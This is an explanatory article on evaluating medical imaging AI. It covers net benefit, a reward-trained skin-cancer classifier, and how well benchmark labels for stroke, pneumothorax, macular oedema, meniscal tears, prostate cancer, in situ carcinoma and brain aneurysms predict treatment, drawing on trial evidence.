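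Studies of prostate biopsy have used different labels for the same procedure. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, scored a model on whether a biopsy found any prostate cancer, which it did in 192 of 740 men. The examples from 2016 and 2019 count only high-grade cancer, because low-grade tumours do not need treatment. Under the earlier label, a model earned credit for finding tumours that the later papers would count as overdiagnosis.

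The formula also assumes that every true positive has the same value. Vickers and colleagues explain that the threshold implicitly includes the effect of treatment, so if a drug works well for only some patients with the label, no single threshold is right for all of them. Net benefit therefore works best with a label close to decision-sufficient.

### Reward tables for skin cancer

A model that chooses among several diagnoses can make many kinds of mistake, and a single threshold may not account for them all. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues asked dermatologists to put a value on each kind of mistake and used those values to train a model (*A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, 2023).

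The starting model was an ordinary neural network trained on 10,015 magnified images of skin lesions. It gave probabilities for seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous group and four benign conditions, including moles. On a separate set of 1,511 images, it recognised only 61.4% of melanomas.

Three dermatologists then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties, with one value for each combination of true diagnosis and model answer. The penalties differed between cancers because melanoma is the deadliest. A second network took the first network's probabilities and numerical summary of the image as input. In training, it chose a diagnosis, received the corresponding value from the table, and learned to estimate the value of each possible answer. It then gave the answer with the highest estimate.

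This can change a diagnosis. Suppose a lesion has a 30% chance of being a melanoma and a 70% chance of being a mole. With made-up values, a correct answer gains 1 point, calling a mole a melanoma loses 1, and calling a melanoma a mole loses 5. The answer "mole" then scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 on average, and "melanoma" scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. The second network should therefore answer "melanoma", even though a mole is more likely.

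The rewards raised sensitivity for melanoma from 61.4% to 79.5%, mostly because the second network identified melanomas that the first had misclassified as moles. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma rose from about 80% to 87%. Barata and colleagues also report that average accuracy rose slightly, from 77.8% to 79.2%, though this average may not reflect every drawback of the rewards.

But the total number of wrong diagnoses rose from 298 to 333. This can happen if the average gives each diagnosis equal weight, however common it is. The sensitivities imply that the second network recognised about 31 more melanomas and 7 more basal cell carcinomas, so it must have made about 73 more errors on the other 1,247 lesions, nearly all of them benign. If all 73 were benign lesions that it called cancer, specificity fell by about six percentage points. In some, it probably confused two harmless conditions,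 which would matter much less. Even if all 73 led to unnecessary treatment, finding 38 more cancers would be worth it for anyone whose treatment threshold is below about 34%, which for skin cancer probably includes most people.

The team then tested whether the model helped doctors. In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed lesions and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, treat locally or excise each one. They answered first without help and then with probabilities from one of the two networks.

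| | No AI | Ordinary network | Network trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Optimal management decisions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

About half of the improvement in management came from having any AI help. The 95% confidence intervals for the two networks overlap (58.0% to 65.3% for the ordinary network and 61.7% to 68.9% for the one trained with rewards), so the extra gain from the rewards is less certain than the gain over no AI.

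The team defined the "optimal" choice from the diagnosis: excision for melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, local treatment for the precancerous group, and dismissal for everything benign. Monitoring therefore never counted as optimal. Like the Tanzanian table for broken bones, this method computes a management label from a diagnostic label. Each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, far more than dermatologists see in routine practice. Management improved most for melanoma, so the overall gain depends partly on that mix.

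### Rewards or thresholds?

Much of the benefit did not require a reward table. In another experiment, ten experts supplied both rewards and probability thresholds, and Barata and colleagues compared both with a "naïve" approach that acts on the most likely diagnosis. When the only options were to excise or dismiss, the naïve approach led to the removal of 78.2% of malignant and precancerous lesions. Applying the experts' thresholds to the ordinary network raised this to 88.9%, and training with their rewards raised it to 88.0%. When local treatment was also an option, thresholds led to the wrong treatment for 5.2% of these lesions, compared with 13.4% for rewards and 21.8% for the naïve approach.

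Using rewards worked best in the most complicated test, which involved 524 patients with many moles. Their 7,375 lesions included 55 melanomas, all at a very early stage.

| Approach | Melanomas removed | Patients with more than three benign lesions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Rewards | 34 | 23 |

The reward model would also have monitored 11 of the other melanomas, along with 3,045 benign lesions (41.6% of all benign lesions). Barata and colleagues point out that expert clinicians follow a similar strategy with high-risk patients. Whether this much follow-up is worthwhile still depends on how much patients mind it and how busy the clinic is.

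The comparison also wasn't quite even. The reward model was trained on patients from this group and assessed each lesion in relation to the same patient's other lesions, while the threshold approach used the ordinary network, which judged each lesion separately. Some of the reward model's advantage may have come from this better information rather than the rewards.

Thresholds are also easier to adjust. A hospital that disagrees with the experts' values can change a threshold in a minute, but it would have to retrain the model to use a new reward table. Barata and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that reinforcement learning is necessarily the best method.

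*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, from 2025, extends net benefit to models with more than two possible outcomes. This could allow researchers to evaluate a seven-diagnosis network without reducing its output to "cancer or not".

### Whose values set the weights

In the skin cancer study, doctors supplied all the values. Barata and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope that doctors and patients will draw up future reward tables together. Involving patients could make a considerable difference. In the blood-clot example from the first section, patients' views of how bad a bleed is compared with a clot moved the threshold from 5.9% to 0.3%.

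Doctors also disagree. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries about ADNEX, the reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations to treat one cancer, while a surgeon using the 40% threshold would accept 1.5.

Vickers and colleagues argue that researchers do not need to ask each patient about their preferences. A study has to establish whether doctors should use the model, and a sensible range of thresholds allows for different preferences. A parent of young children may want a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes medical procedures may want one only at a higher risk. If the model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, doctors should use it for both patients. If this is true for only part of the range, the model is useful only for some patients, or its value is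 unproven.

Decision curves are useful in practice, but *The continuous net benefit*, published in February 2026, points out that they assume a patient's threshold is unrelated to how well the model works for that patient. Suppose half of the cancers are in younger patients, who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer, and half are in older patients, who would accept one only at 20%. If the model finds 65% of the cancers in the younger group and 95% in the older group, its overall sensitivity is 80%. The decision curve would use 80% at the 5% threshold, although the model's sensitivity is only 65% for the patients with that threshold. Separate curves for younger and older patients would reveal the problem.

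Another option is to report the average net benefit over the range. A simple average treats all thresholds in the range as equally common, which they probably are not. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* describes an average weighted by how many people hold each threshold. This is better in principle, but it requires finding out what patients' thresholds are.

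### What current guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. They recommend that every study report four things:

- AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed ones
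- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition

Researchers can also report sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures. Van Calster and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy or the F1 score, because a model with correct probabilities can score worse on these measures than one with incorrect probabilities. Similarly, when they corrected the probabilities from ADNEX, which had underestimated the risk of cancer, most of the summary measures based on counting right and wrong classifications got worse. F1, which Migayo and colleagues used for their fracture network, was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of the review's main criteria. It leaves out true negatives, and its value depends on which class is treated as positive.

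*Metrics reloaded* (2022) focuses on image analysis. A consortium of 73 experts developed it through several rounds of surveys and workshops. Researchers answer questions about their task to find suitable measures. If some confusions between classes are worse than others, the consortium generally recommends expected cost, which weights each type of error separately. It recommends net benefit when the decision rule comes from weighing costs and benefits. AUC is its default for measuring how well a model separates classes across cut-offs.

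The two sets of guidance differ in places, partly because *Metrics reloaded* covers more kinds of task. It still recommends F scores for some tasks and average precision, which also ignores true negatives, for some others. When a model marks individual lesions on a scan, true negatives can't be counted because there is no limit to the number of places it correctly left unmarked, so AUC and specificity are invalid for that task. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about lesion detection, so a developer of such a model would have to count results by patient to follow their advice.

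Researchers also disagree about AUC itself. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, call it misleading to evaluate models on overall AUC, because this treats all thresholds as equally relevant. They would select models by average net benefit, or by an AUC limited to clinically relevant thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues reply to similar criticisms that AUC is a good measure of how well a model separates patients, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of usefulness. They also oppose limiting AUC to the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity, because that brings in an unstated judgement about how serious each kind of error is. Both groups want net benefit reported, so the dispute makes little difference to a study that follows either.

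Experts also disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. *Metrics reloaded* recommends intervals for all measures. Vickers and colleagues argue that a person choosing between two bus routes should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That makes sense when someone has to choose and can switch freely, but it is less convincing for a hospital that would have to buy and install a new model. In the two-model example, model B's advantage on need for treatment comes from finding four more patients and producing 19 fewer false positives, and a hospital would reasonably want to know whether that would happen again.

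Researchers still rarely report net benefit at clinically relevant thresholds, according to Cabitza and colleagues. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) describes an analysis of image-analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022. In a quarter of the competitions, the organizers justified their choice of measure by saying that it was commonly used. In more than half, they gave no justification.

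## Does the label settle the treatment? The evidence by condition

Weighting errors by their consequences works best when treatment helps nearly everyone who has the label. Testing this requires trials that treat some people with the label and leave others untreated, or treat them only if they get worse. Such trials exist for most of the conditions below, all of which appear in imaging benchmarks. For unruptured brain aneurysms, doctors rely mainly on what happened to untreated patients.

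Strictly speaking, hardly any label settles the treatment, because a patient can always refuse it. It is more useful to ask how often doctors should depart from the treatment a label suggests, and why.

### Stroke in a large artery

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. In a thrombectomy, a doctor threads a catheter up to the clot and pulls the clot out. "Large-vessel occlusion" usually means a clot in the internal carotid artery or in M1, the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. Developers commonly score stroke software on whether it finds this blockage on a CT angiogram, while in public challenges such as ISLES 2024, the task is to outline the damaged brain tissue.

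Prabhakaran (2026), in *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, gives thrombectomy the strongest class of recommendation for these patients if they meet four conditions:

- they arrive within six hours of the first symptoms
- they score at least 6 on the NIHSS, a scale of stroke severity from 0 to 42
- they had little or no disability before the stroke
- their ASPECTS, a CT score from 0 to 10 that falls as more of the brain looks damaged, is at least 3

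The evidence for thrombectomy is unusually strong. In two trials of patients who arrived later than six hours but still had brain tissue to save, one more patient ended up independent for every 2.8 treated in one trial and every 3.6 in the other. Old age often changes the plan for a broken hip, but it matters less here. In the pooled early trials, patients aged 80 or over had 3.68 times the odds of a better result on the disability scale with thrombectomy (95% confidence interval 1.95 to 6.92). Delay matters a great deal. Among patients whose arteries doctors reopened, each extra hour lowered the chance of independence by about five percentage points.

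Patient-level factors still matter in some cases. The recommendation weakens to "reasonable" for people with mild disability before the stroke and to "might be reasonable" for those with moderate disability, for whom no randomised trial has been completed. Under the Australian and New Zealand guideline, doctors should consider frailty, other illnesses and the wishes of the patient or family, according to *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke*.

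Severity may soon matter less to the thrombectomy decision than the guideline implies. In *研究为轻型卒中大血管闭塞治疗提供中国证据*, 叶 (2026) reports on the Chinese MILD-MT trial, which enrolled 300 patients with a large-vessel occlusion but only mild symptoms. After 90 days, 69.4% of the thrombectomy group had a good functional outcome, compared with 50.0% of the medication-only group. The team selected patients by perfusion imaging, so the result does not cover every mild stroke, but it brings the occlusion label closer to being enough to decide treatment.

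When a patient with large-vessel stroke arrives after the first day, the label is the same but no longer comes close to settling the treatment. *In selected patients with anterior-circulation large-vessel stroke 24-72 hours after onset* (Shannon, 2026) summarises a Chinese trial in which thrombectomy on the second or third day improved function but also caused more bleeding and more deaths. A patient who fears disability more than death might accept that trade-off, but another might not.

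### Stroke in a medium artery

The results were very different for blockages further along the arteries. *Endovascular Treatment for Stroke Due to Occlusion of Medium or Distal Vessels* (Psychogios, Brehm and Fischer, 2025) reports the DISTAL trial, which randomly assigned 543 patients with a median NIHSS score of 6 to thrombectomy plus medical treatment or medical treatment alone. Thrombectomy did not reduce disability at 90 days (common odds ratio for improvement 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.22), and 5.9% of the thrombectomy group had a symptomatic brain haemorrhage, compared with 2.6% of the group given medical treatment alone.

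ESCAPE-MeVO, a 530-patient trial published at the same time, also found no benefit from thrombectomy. Excellent outcomes occurred in 41.6% of the thrombectomy group and 43.1% of the usual-care group, and deaths in 13.3% and 8.4%. Even a model that detects medium-vessel occlusions perfectly would not have given these patients' doctors a good reason to perform thrombectomy.

In May 2026 a third large trial found a benefit from thrombectomy. *Endovascular Treatment of Medium-Vessel-Occlusion Strokes* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes ORIENTAL-MeVO, which enrolled 564 patients at 48 Chinese centres. The trial aimed to include only patients scoring 6 or more on the NIHSS, and the median score was 10. After 90 days, 58.6% of the thrombectomy group were independent, compared with 46.6% of the control group. The procedure mainly moved patients from moderate disability to little or none, and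 did not change how many died or became severely disabled.

Hu and colleagues think severity is the likely explanation, since patients with mild strokes often recover anyway. Their subgroups partly support this, although they warn against drawing causal conclusions from them. They report results for two different cut-offs, and subtracting one from the other gives three groups:

| NIHSS score | Independent after thrombectomy | Independent without it |
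|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 52 of 70 (74%) | 54 of 72 (75%) |
| 8 or 9 | 38 of 49 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| 10 or more | 74 of 161 (46%) | 57 of 161 (35%) |

The gain peaks at scores of 8 and 9 and then shrinks, which should not happen if severity alone decides who benefits. The middle group is small, though, and chance probably accounts for much of its 36-point difference. DISTAL also found no benefit among patients with scores above 5 (common odds ratio 1.02), but the confidence interval (0.69 to 1.51) does not rule one out.

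The Chinese patients were also younger, and only 36.6% received clot-dissolving drugs, compared with 65.4% in DISTAL. These differences could also matter. Still, the three trials establish that the label "medium-vessel occlusion" is not enough to decide treatment. Similarly, Xu, Bao and Wei (2026) write in *Endovascular thrombectomy for acute ischemic stroke* that doctors should distinguish between being able to reach a clot and being able to help the patient by removing it.

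### How large-core trials changed the ASPECTS score

ASPECTS divides the territory of the middle cerebral artery into ten regions and subtracts a point for each one that looks damaged. The early thrombectomy trials mostly left out patients with low scores because, according to *Long-term outcomes of endovascular thrombectomy vs. medical care*, doctors believed the damaged tissue was beyond saving and feared that restoring its blood supply would make it bleed. Earlier guidelines therefore limited thrombectomy to scores of 6 or more, so in practice a score of 5 meant no thrombectomy.

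Six randomised trials then tested that belief in patients with large areas of damage, and five found a benefit. Among patients with scores of 3 to 5, 19.5% became independent after thrombectomy, compared with 7.5% after medical care alone, or about one additional independent person for every eight treated. Prabhakaran's guideline now gives treatment within six hours the same class of recommendation at a score of 3 as at a score of 10.

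The trials also changed how the score is interpreted. Researchers had treated dark areas on the early scan as dead tissue, but the guideline now describes them as predictors of damage that are "not synonymous with entirely irreversible tissue loss".

The new rule therefore changes which scoring errors affect treatment. Under the old rule, a model that read a true score of 5 as 6 turned a patient who would not have been offered thrombectomy into a candidate for it. Under the new rule, that error makes no difference in the first six hours, but reading a 3 as a 2, which used to be harmless, weakens the recommendation. How often models land on the correct side of 6, which some benchmarks report, thus matters less than it did. *Predictors of functional outcome after endovascular thrombectomy in patients with large ischemic core* notes that agreement between human readers on plain CT is limited,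 so they cannot settle every borderline case either.

The treatment decision also depends more on the patient's preferences when the score is low. Even with treatment, about four in five of these patients did not regain independence, and the guideline calls discussion with the patient or family "essential" where feasible. The tr

ials also enrolled a favourable group, which *Effectiveness of endovascular thrombectomy in large-core ischemic stroke* describes as often younger, in good health beforehand and with few other illnesses. An exploratory analysis of one trial found no functional benefit in patients with at least 26 ml of severely darkened brain, and two scans with the same ASPECTS may differ in that volume.

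### Pneumothorax

Large chest X-ray collections such as CheXpert label pneumothorax as present or absent, while the 2019 SIIM-ACR challenge required models to outline the air. An outline gives the size, which doctors most needed to know at the time. The 2010 British guideline generally advised watching a primary pneumothorax of less than 2 cm in a patient without marked breathlessness, and considering intervention for a larger one.

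*Conservative versus Interventional Treatment for Spontaneous Pneumothorax* (Brown, 2020) tested whether large pneumothoraces need draining. At 39 hospitals in Australia and New Zealand, the team randomly assigned 316 patients aged 14 to 50 to a chest tube or observation. All had a first primary pneumothorax on one side, and the air took up about two thirds of the lung on average by the formula the team used.

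Doctors watched patients in the conservative group for at least four hours and sent them home if they could walk comfortably without extra oxygen. Doctors could intervene if pain or breathlessness persisted or stopped the patient moving about, if the patient no longer wanted to wait, or if blood pressure, breathing or oxygen levels became unstable. An enlarging pneumothorax on a second X-ray justified intervention only if the patient was also unstable, so an image alone could not trigger treatment.

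Under these rules, 137 of the 162 patients in the conservative group (84.6%) never needed a procedure. The conservative group spent an average of 1.6 days in hospital, compared with 6.1 days for the intervention group, and 3.7% had a serious adverse event, compared with 12.3%. The lung collapsed again within a year in 8.8% of the conservative group and 16.8% of the intervention group.

The main result is less secure, and Brown's team calls the evidence "modest". The lung had fully re-expanded within eight weeks in 94.4% of the conservative group and 98.5% of the intervention group, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard. But many patients had no X-ray by then. When the team counted patients with late X-rays as failures, the gap grew to 11 percentage points, too large to meet the standard.

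That weakness concerns the X-ray findings more than how patients felt. Symptoms cleared after a median of 14 days in the conservative group and 15.5 days in the intervention group, although the lung took 30 days to re-expand on X-ray in the conservative group and 16 in the intervention group. A typical untreated patient could therefore feel well for about two weeks while a model still correctly detected a pneumothorax. The treating doctors also knew which patients had received a tube. When radiologists without that information reread the available eight-week X-rays, they judged the lung re-expanded in 94.8% of the conservative group and 91.9% of the intervention group, which reverses the original order.

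Roberts and colleagues' 2023 British advice to base treatment on symptoms instead of size rests partly on consensus, which seems right given the missing data. The trial also found no sign that the effect of treatment depended on size, although it was too small to rule that out. The trial provides little evidence about older patients with lung disease, and nearly three quarters of the people the team assessed met at least one exclusion criterion, but the label "pneumothorax" covers all of them.

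### Diabetic macular oedema

In diabetic macular oedema, fluid leaks into the centre of the retina and can blur vision. In 2018, Kermany and colleagues released a widely used public set of retinal scans with four labels: diabetic macular oedema, abnormal new blood vessels, drusen (yellowish deposits) and normal. They grouped the first two as needing urgent referral.

Injections into the eye clearly help people who have already lost vision. The RISE and RIDE trials enrolled 759 patients with vision between 20/40 and 20/320. After two years, 34% to 46% of those given the drug ranibizumab could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart, compared with 12% to 18% of those given sham injections.

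In Protocol V, the DRCR Retina Network, an American research group, studied people with the same fluid but good vision. It randomly assigned 702 adults with vision of 20/25 or better to aflibercept injections, laser treatment or observation. People in the last two groups received injections if their vision got worse. After two years, 16% of the injection group had lost at least five letters, compared with 17% of the laser group and 19% of the observation group. Average vision was 20/20 in all three. About two thirds of the observation group never needed an injection.

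The scan label is therefore correct for both kinds of patient, but it supports injecting now in one and waiting in the other. A technician can tell them apart in a few minutes with an eye chart. Benchmark builders could easily store visual acuity with each scan, and a model could then distinguish patients who need an injection now from those who can wait.

Visual acuity would settle most of these decisions, but waiting also depends on regular follow-up. The observation group did well because staff checked their eyes regularly and treated anyone who got worse. A patient who lives far from a clinic or has missed earlier appointments may be safer with early treatment, even at 20/20.

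### Torn menisci and narrow spinal canals

The menisci are two pads of cartilage in the knee. MRNet, a public set of 1,370 knee MRI scans from Stanford, labels each scan by whether it shows a meniscal tear. But tears are common in people whose knees feel fine. Englund and colleagues (2008) scanned 991 people aged 50 to 90 from one Massachusetts town, without selecting them for knee problems. Of those with a tear, 61% had felt no pain, aching or stiffness in the previous month.

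A tear should change a doctor's mind only a little about where the pain comes from. Among people in that study with signs of osteoarthritis on X-ray, 63% of those with frequent knee symptoms had a tear, as did 60% of those without such symptoms. The ratio is 1.05, so finding a tear barely shifts the odds. Among people without osteoarthritis, the figures were 32% and 23%, which makes a tear more informative but still weak evidence.

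In the FIDELITY trial in Finland, trimming a degenerative meniscal tear improved knee scores no more than sham surgery did. Sihvonen and colleagues (2013) enrolled 146 people aged 35 to 65 who had symptoms of a degenerative tear and no osteoarthritis. They looked inside every knee through a narrow scope, then either trimmed the meniscus or only pretended to. A year later, scores on a 100-point knee scale had risen by 21.7 points in the surgery group and 23.3 points in the sham group. In an unblinded study without a sham group, researchers could easily have credited the operation with that improvement.

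The result applies to tears from wear. The trial excluded patients whose knees locked because of a torn flap after an injury. MRNet labels both kinds of tear "meniscal tear", so a model could get a perfect score without separating the patients who may need an operation from those who almost certainly don't.

Grading lumbar stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back, also doesn't settle whether to treat it. In its 2024 challenge, the Radiological Society of North America asked models to grade narrowing as normal/mild, moderate, or severe. Ishimoto and colleagues (2013) scanned 938 people from the general population in Wakayama, Japan, and found severe narrowing of the central canal in 30.4%. Only 17.5% of those with severe narrowing had symptoms from it, so the other 82.5% had no such symptoms for surgery to relieve.

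Surgery seems to help some people who have symptoms. The American SPORT trial randomly assigned 289 patients with stenosis and persistent leg symptoms to surgery or non-surgical care. After two years, the group assigned to surgery was 7.8 points better on a 100-point pain scale (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 14.1), with no clear difference in physical function. But by then 43% of the non-surgical group had had an operation and a third of the surgical group had not, which probably hid some of the benefit. The trial also had no sham surgery group, so some of the pain difference may have been a placebo effect, which the knee trial shows can be large.

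### Low-risk prostate cancer and ductal carcinoma in situ

Even the label "cancer" may not settle treatment, because of overdiagnosis, and prostate benchmarks partly allow for this. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) describes PI-CAI-2B, a model with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89 in three outside groups of patients. Its target was cancer of grade group 2 or higher, so the lowest grade, which doctors usually monitor, counts as a negative, just as having no cancer does.

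This label is sensible for deciding on a biopsy, but the same cut-off had very different effects in different screening groups. In one, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists had but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another, it reduced unnecessary biopsies by over 19% while finding a similar number of important cancers.

A positive biopsy leads to a harder decision. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with cancer confined to the prostate to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. About three quarters had the lowest grade. Hamdy and colleagues published the 15-year results in 2023:

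| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Surgery roughly halved the spread of cancer without clearly saving lives, and it had lasting side effects. Six years after treatment began, 17% of the surgery group wore pads for leaking urine, compared with 8% of the monitoring group and 4% of the radiotherapy group. Men can reasonably choose different treatments depending on whether they fear the spread of cancer or incontinence more. Their age and health matter too, since 21.7% of the men in the trial died, but only 2.7% died of prostate cancer.

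In ProtecT, 61% of the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy by 15 years, so the trial does not show that monitoring means no treatment. It compared treating everyone immediately with treating only those whose disease seemed to progress. Under the second approach, a quarter of the men were still alive and had not had any treatment.

Ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth of abnormal cells inside the milk ducts that has not invaded the surrounding breast tissue. Microscope-image benchmarks such as BACH (2018) have a separate category for "in situ carcinoma". Surgeons have usually removed the growth, sometimes with the whole breast, because it can become invasive and doctors cannot reliably predict which cases will.

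The COMET trial (Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared surgery with monitoring in 957 women with hormone-sensitive disease of grade 1 or 2. Within two years, doctors had found invasive cancer in the same breast in 5.9% of the women assigned to surgery and 4.2% of those assigned to monitoring. Monitoring met the trial's criterion for being noninferior to surgery.

This result is encouraging but early. Only 264 of the 484 women in the surgery group had an operation for the condition, so the groups were more alike than planned. Pathologists examining tissue removed in surgery can find invasive cancer that was already there, so some cancers in the monitoring group may have gone undiscovered. In situ disease can also take many years to become invasive. For now, whether monitoring is an option depends on grade, hormone sensitivity and the woman's preference, none of which is in the label "in situ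 carcinoma".

### Unruptured brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall. Most brain aneurysms never burst, but one that does can kill or disable. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a test of Aidoc's detection software on 3,856 CT angiograms at an American hospital group. The software found 55 aneurysms that radiologists had not reported, which raised the total found by 39%. Its sensitivity was 84.6%, against 71.8% for the radiologists.

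Whether those 55 people are better off depends largely on the size and site of their aneurysms. Wiebers and colleagues (2003) followed 1,692 untreated patients in an international study. Among those who had never had a brain bleed from another aneurysm, the chance of rupture over five years was:

| Size | Front of the brain's circulation | Back of the circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 mm | 0% | 2.5% |
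| 7–12 mm | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| 13–24 mm | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| 25 mm or more | 40% | 50% |

Here "back" includes the posterior communicating artery. Doctors had chosen to leave these aneurysms alone, so the figures may understate the danger of those they treated. The PHASES score, which Greving and colleagues built from 8,382 patients in 2014, uses more factors, including the patient's population, blood pressure, age and earlier bleeding, and the aneurysm's size and site. Its five-year rupture risks range from 0.25% to more than 15%.

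Algra and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies of preventive treatment and found complications in about 5% of patients treated through a catheter and 8% of those who had open surgery. If each of the 55 extra aneurysms had a 1% chance of rupturing within five years, leaving them all untreated would lead to an average of about 0.55 ruptures over that time. Treating them all by catheter would cause complications in about three people.

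Age can reverse the decision even when size and site are the same. Take an aneurysm with a constant 0.5% chance of rupture each year. Someone with 40 years to live has a lifetime risk of

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

For someone with eight years to live, it is about 4%. If a complication were as bad as a rupture, a 5% procedural risk would be worth taking for the first person but not for the second. Ruptures are usually worse, so a lower rupture risk would justify treatment for both, but their risks still differ.

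The Radiological Society of North America's 2025 aneurysm challenge asked models to report whether an aneurysm was present and in which of 13 sites. Site is one of the factors that decide treatment. Size would be easy to add because it can be measured from the image, but age and blood pressure are in the patient's notes. A randomised trial of treatment against observation would give firmer evidence on whether to treat than comparing separate risk estimates, but one such trial, TEAM, stopped after recruiting only 80 patients.

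### The six conditions compared

| Condition | Benchmark label | What else decides treatment | Main evidence | How far the label settles treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Large-vessel occlusion | Time, severity, earlier disability | Randomised trials; Prabhakaran's guideline | Nearly, on the first day |
| Pneumothorax | Present or absent | Symptoms, stability, lung disease | Brown's trial; Roberts and colleagues | Little |
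| Diabetic macular oedema | Present or absent | Visual acuity | Protocol V; RISE and RIDE | Little without acuity, largely with it |
| Meniscal tear; lumbar stenosis | Tear; grade of narrowing | Symptoms and their cause | FIDELITY; SPORT | Very little |
| Low-risk prostate cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ | Cancer grade; in situ carcinoma | Life expectancy, preferences, tumour biology | ProtecT; COMET | Little |
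| Unruptured aneurysm | Present, with site | Size, age, rupture risk | Follow-up studies; no completed trial | Very little |

### What makes a label strong

The clearest difference between large-vessel stroke and the other conditions is that doctors cannot wait and see. Protocol V, ProtecT, COMET and the pneumothorax trial all compared treating now with treating later if necessary. The benefit *B* in the threshold formula is then

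*B* = result of treating now − result of waiting and treating if needed

When waiting is safe, *B* can be close to zero even for a treatment that works very well, such as injections for macular oedema. Small harms or inconveniences, which differ from patient to patient, can then change the decision. In a stroke, brain tissue dies during the wait, so *B* stays large.

A larger average benefit also means that fewer patients would do better without treatment. Suppose patients' expected benefits follow a bell curve. If the average is twice the standard deviation, about 2% of patients would do better without treatment. If it is half the standard deviation, about 31% would. The benefit can therefore vary a good deal between patients without making the label a worse guide to treatment, provided the average is high enough. Thrombectomy has a smaller average benefit, if any, in medium-vessel stroke,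 where the severity of the stroke may determine whether the procedure is worthwhile.

Competing risks weaken a label in a different way. A man of 80 with slow-growing prostate cancer will probably die of something else, so treatment has little time to produce benefits that outweigh its side effects. The same is true of repairing an aneurysm at his age. The benefits of thrombectomy outweigh its risks within weeks, which is probably why it still helps people over 80.

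A trial's results can support treating patients on the basis of a label if the label matches the trial's entry criteria. The retinopathy category "treatment-requiring" does so using findings in the eye alone. For stroke, a matching label would have to be something like "large-vessel occlusion, within six hours, NIHSS of 6 or more, no earlier disability, ASPECTS of 3 or more". That label would nearly settle treatment, but most of the added facts come from outside the scan. Benchmark builders who have those facts could instead restrict the test set to patients who meet the criteria. The score would then apply to patients whose clots are usually removed once found.

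Matching a trial's criteria is not always enough. ProtecT had clear criteria too, and its participants still had good reasons to choose differently.

### When a trial makes a label out of date

As with the Garden types, a change in treatment can make a recorded decision wrong even though the finding is still correct. An archive that records "not eligible for thrombectomy" for an ASPECTS of 5, or "needs drainage" for every 3 cm pneumothorax, now contains wrong answers, and a model trained on it would learn to repeat them.

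The recommended treatment can change quickly. In early 2026, Prabhakaran's guideline put thrombectomy for most medium-vessel occlusions in its "no benefit" class, which was a fair reading of the trials available. ORIENTAL-MeVO came out in May. If a benchmark released between the two had used "do not remove the clot" as its answer, that answer would have been in dispute within months. It might still be right in Europe, where DISTAL enrolled nearly all its patients, but wrong for severe strokes in China.

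As with hip fractures, it helps to record the detailed finding, which for stroke means the exact artery and the full ASPECTS instead of "eligible" or "ineligible". Benchmark builders could then keep the rule that links findings to treatment in a separate, dated file and recompute old scores when the rule changes. Patient-level factors need the same care, because nobody could use a benchmark that left out all strokes with an NIHSS score below 6 to examine the patients whom MILD-MT has now made candidates for treatment.

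The length of a trial's follow-up helps indicate how likely a label is to need revision. ProtecT has followed men for 15 years, so another year of data will probably not change much. COMET's main result covers only two years of a disease that may take ten or more to become dangerous, so anyone who adopts "monitor" as the benchmark answer for low-risk in situ carcinoma today should expect to revisit it.

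## Does the choice of label change which model looks best?

Developers and hospitals often pick the model that ranks first on a benchmark. This is reasonable if any sensible label would put the same model first, but if two defensible labels produce different rankings, a leaderboard alone cannot show which model is more useful. Researchers have measured how the choice of label affects rankings for chest X-rays, where the label can come from an expert who looks at the image or from the radiologist's written report.

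### The same X-rays labelled twice

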